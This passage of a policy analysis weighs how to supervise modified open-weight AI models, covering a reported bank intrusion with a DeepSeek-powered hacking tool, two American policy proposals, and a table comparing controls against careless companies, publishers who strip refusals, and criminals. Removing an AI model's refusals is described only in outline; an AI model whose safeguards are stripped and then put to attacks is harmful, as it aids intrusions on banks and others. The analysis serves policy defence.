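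This approach does not restrict legitimate users of open models, but it involves far more organisations than any other approach. Many have little money or staff for security, and some will always act too late. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even large banks were vulnerable, so smaller organisations probably need direct help as well as rules.

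### Two American proposals

The Korean case comes from the report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China produced after a seven-month investigation. The report's main political aim is to keep American companies from depending on Chinese technology. The committees' chairmen compare open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and good enough. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen point out that a model is harder to trace because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

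The report groups its recommendations under five headings:

- build an American alternative
- know what is running
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction, meaning unauthorised distillation
- set durable rules and work with allies.

Two of these fit the problem of modified models well. Identifying which models are in use would address the committees' finding that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track, and the same records would help a company learn that its model was derived from a faulty one. Stronger defences work against any attacker. The other three are at least as much about competition with China as about modified models. Building an American alternative might reduce dependence on Beijing, but someone could remove the refusals from an American model just as easily if it had no better protection.

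The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also wants to keep China from dominating open-weight AI. It proposes that Congress grant American AI companies the safe harbour from antitrust law they have asked for, which would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the companies would commit to the regular, independently evaluated releases that the institute recommends.

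The evaluation is the most useful part for safety, because it would give outsiders a say before any weights became public. But the bargain would apply only to companies that wanted the safe harbour, so it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Cooperation against distillation would tend to lengthen the capability lag, while regular releases would shorten it if they included models stronger than the best Chinese ones. Releasing only older models that were weaker than those already available would add little danger.

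Both proposals assume that Americans will keep using open models, and both favor American ones. One reason for this preference comes from an August 2026 article in Just Security, which argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models. The argument is convincing on market share, but it doesn't establish that any particular American release is safe.

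### How each point applies to three cases

The table compares these points of supervision for three kinds of modifier. The first is a careless company that accidentally weakened a model's refusals while adapting it for customer service. The second is a publisher that removes refusals on purpose and uploads the modified models. The third is a technically capable criminal who runs an altered model on privately owned hardware.

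| Point of supervision | Careless company | Publisher of altered models | Capable criminal with own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release by the developer | Helps if the delay leads to better safeguards or warnings | Works only while the weights remain unpublished | Works only until somebody publishes an equally capable model |
| Export order after publication | Little effect | Little effect on existing copies | No effect |
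| Model hub | Can warn the company about a faulty parent model | Can remove the models, but the publisher can move elsewhere | Little effect, as one copy from any source is enough |
| Hosting service | Can filter requests and answers despite the weaker refusals | Can refuse to run the models or can filter their use | No effect |
| Cloud provider | Little effect, as the job is small and looks ordinary | Little effect, for the same reason | No effect |
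| Guidance, duties or liability for modifiers | Works well, as the company wants to comply | Works if the authorities can identify the publisher | Little effect beyond existing criminal law |
| Synthetic DNA screening | Rarely relevant | Doesn't stop publication, but limits what users can make | Can block a biological attack that needs ordered DNA |
| Stronger cyber defences | Limit the damage if someone misuses the model | Limit what users of the models can do | Work whichever model the criminal uses |
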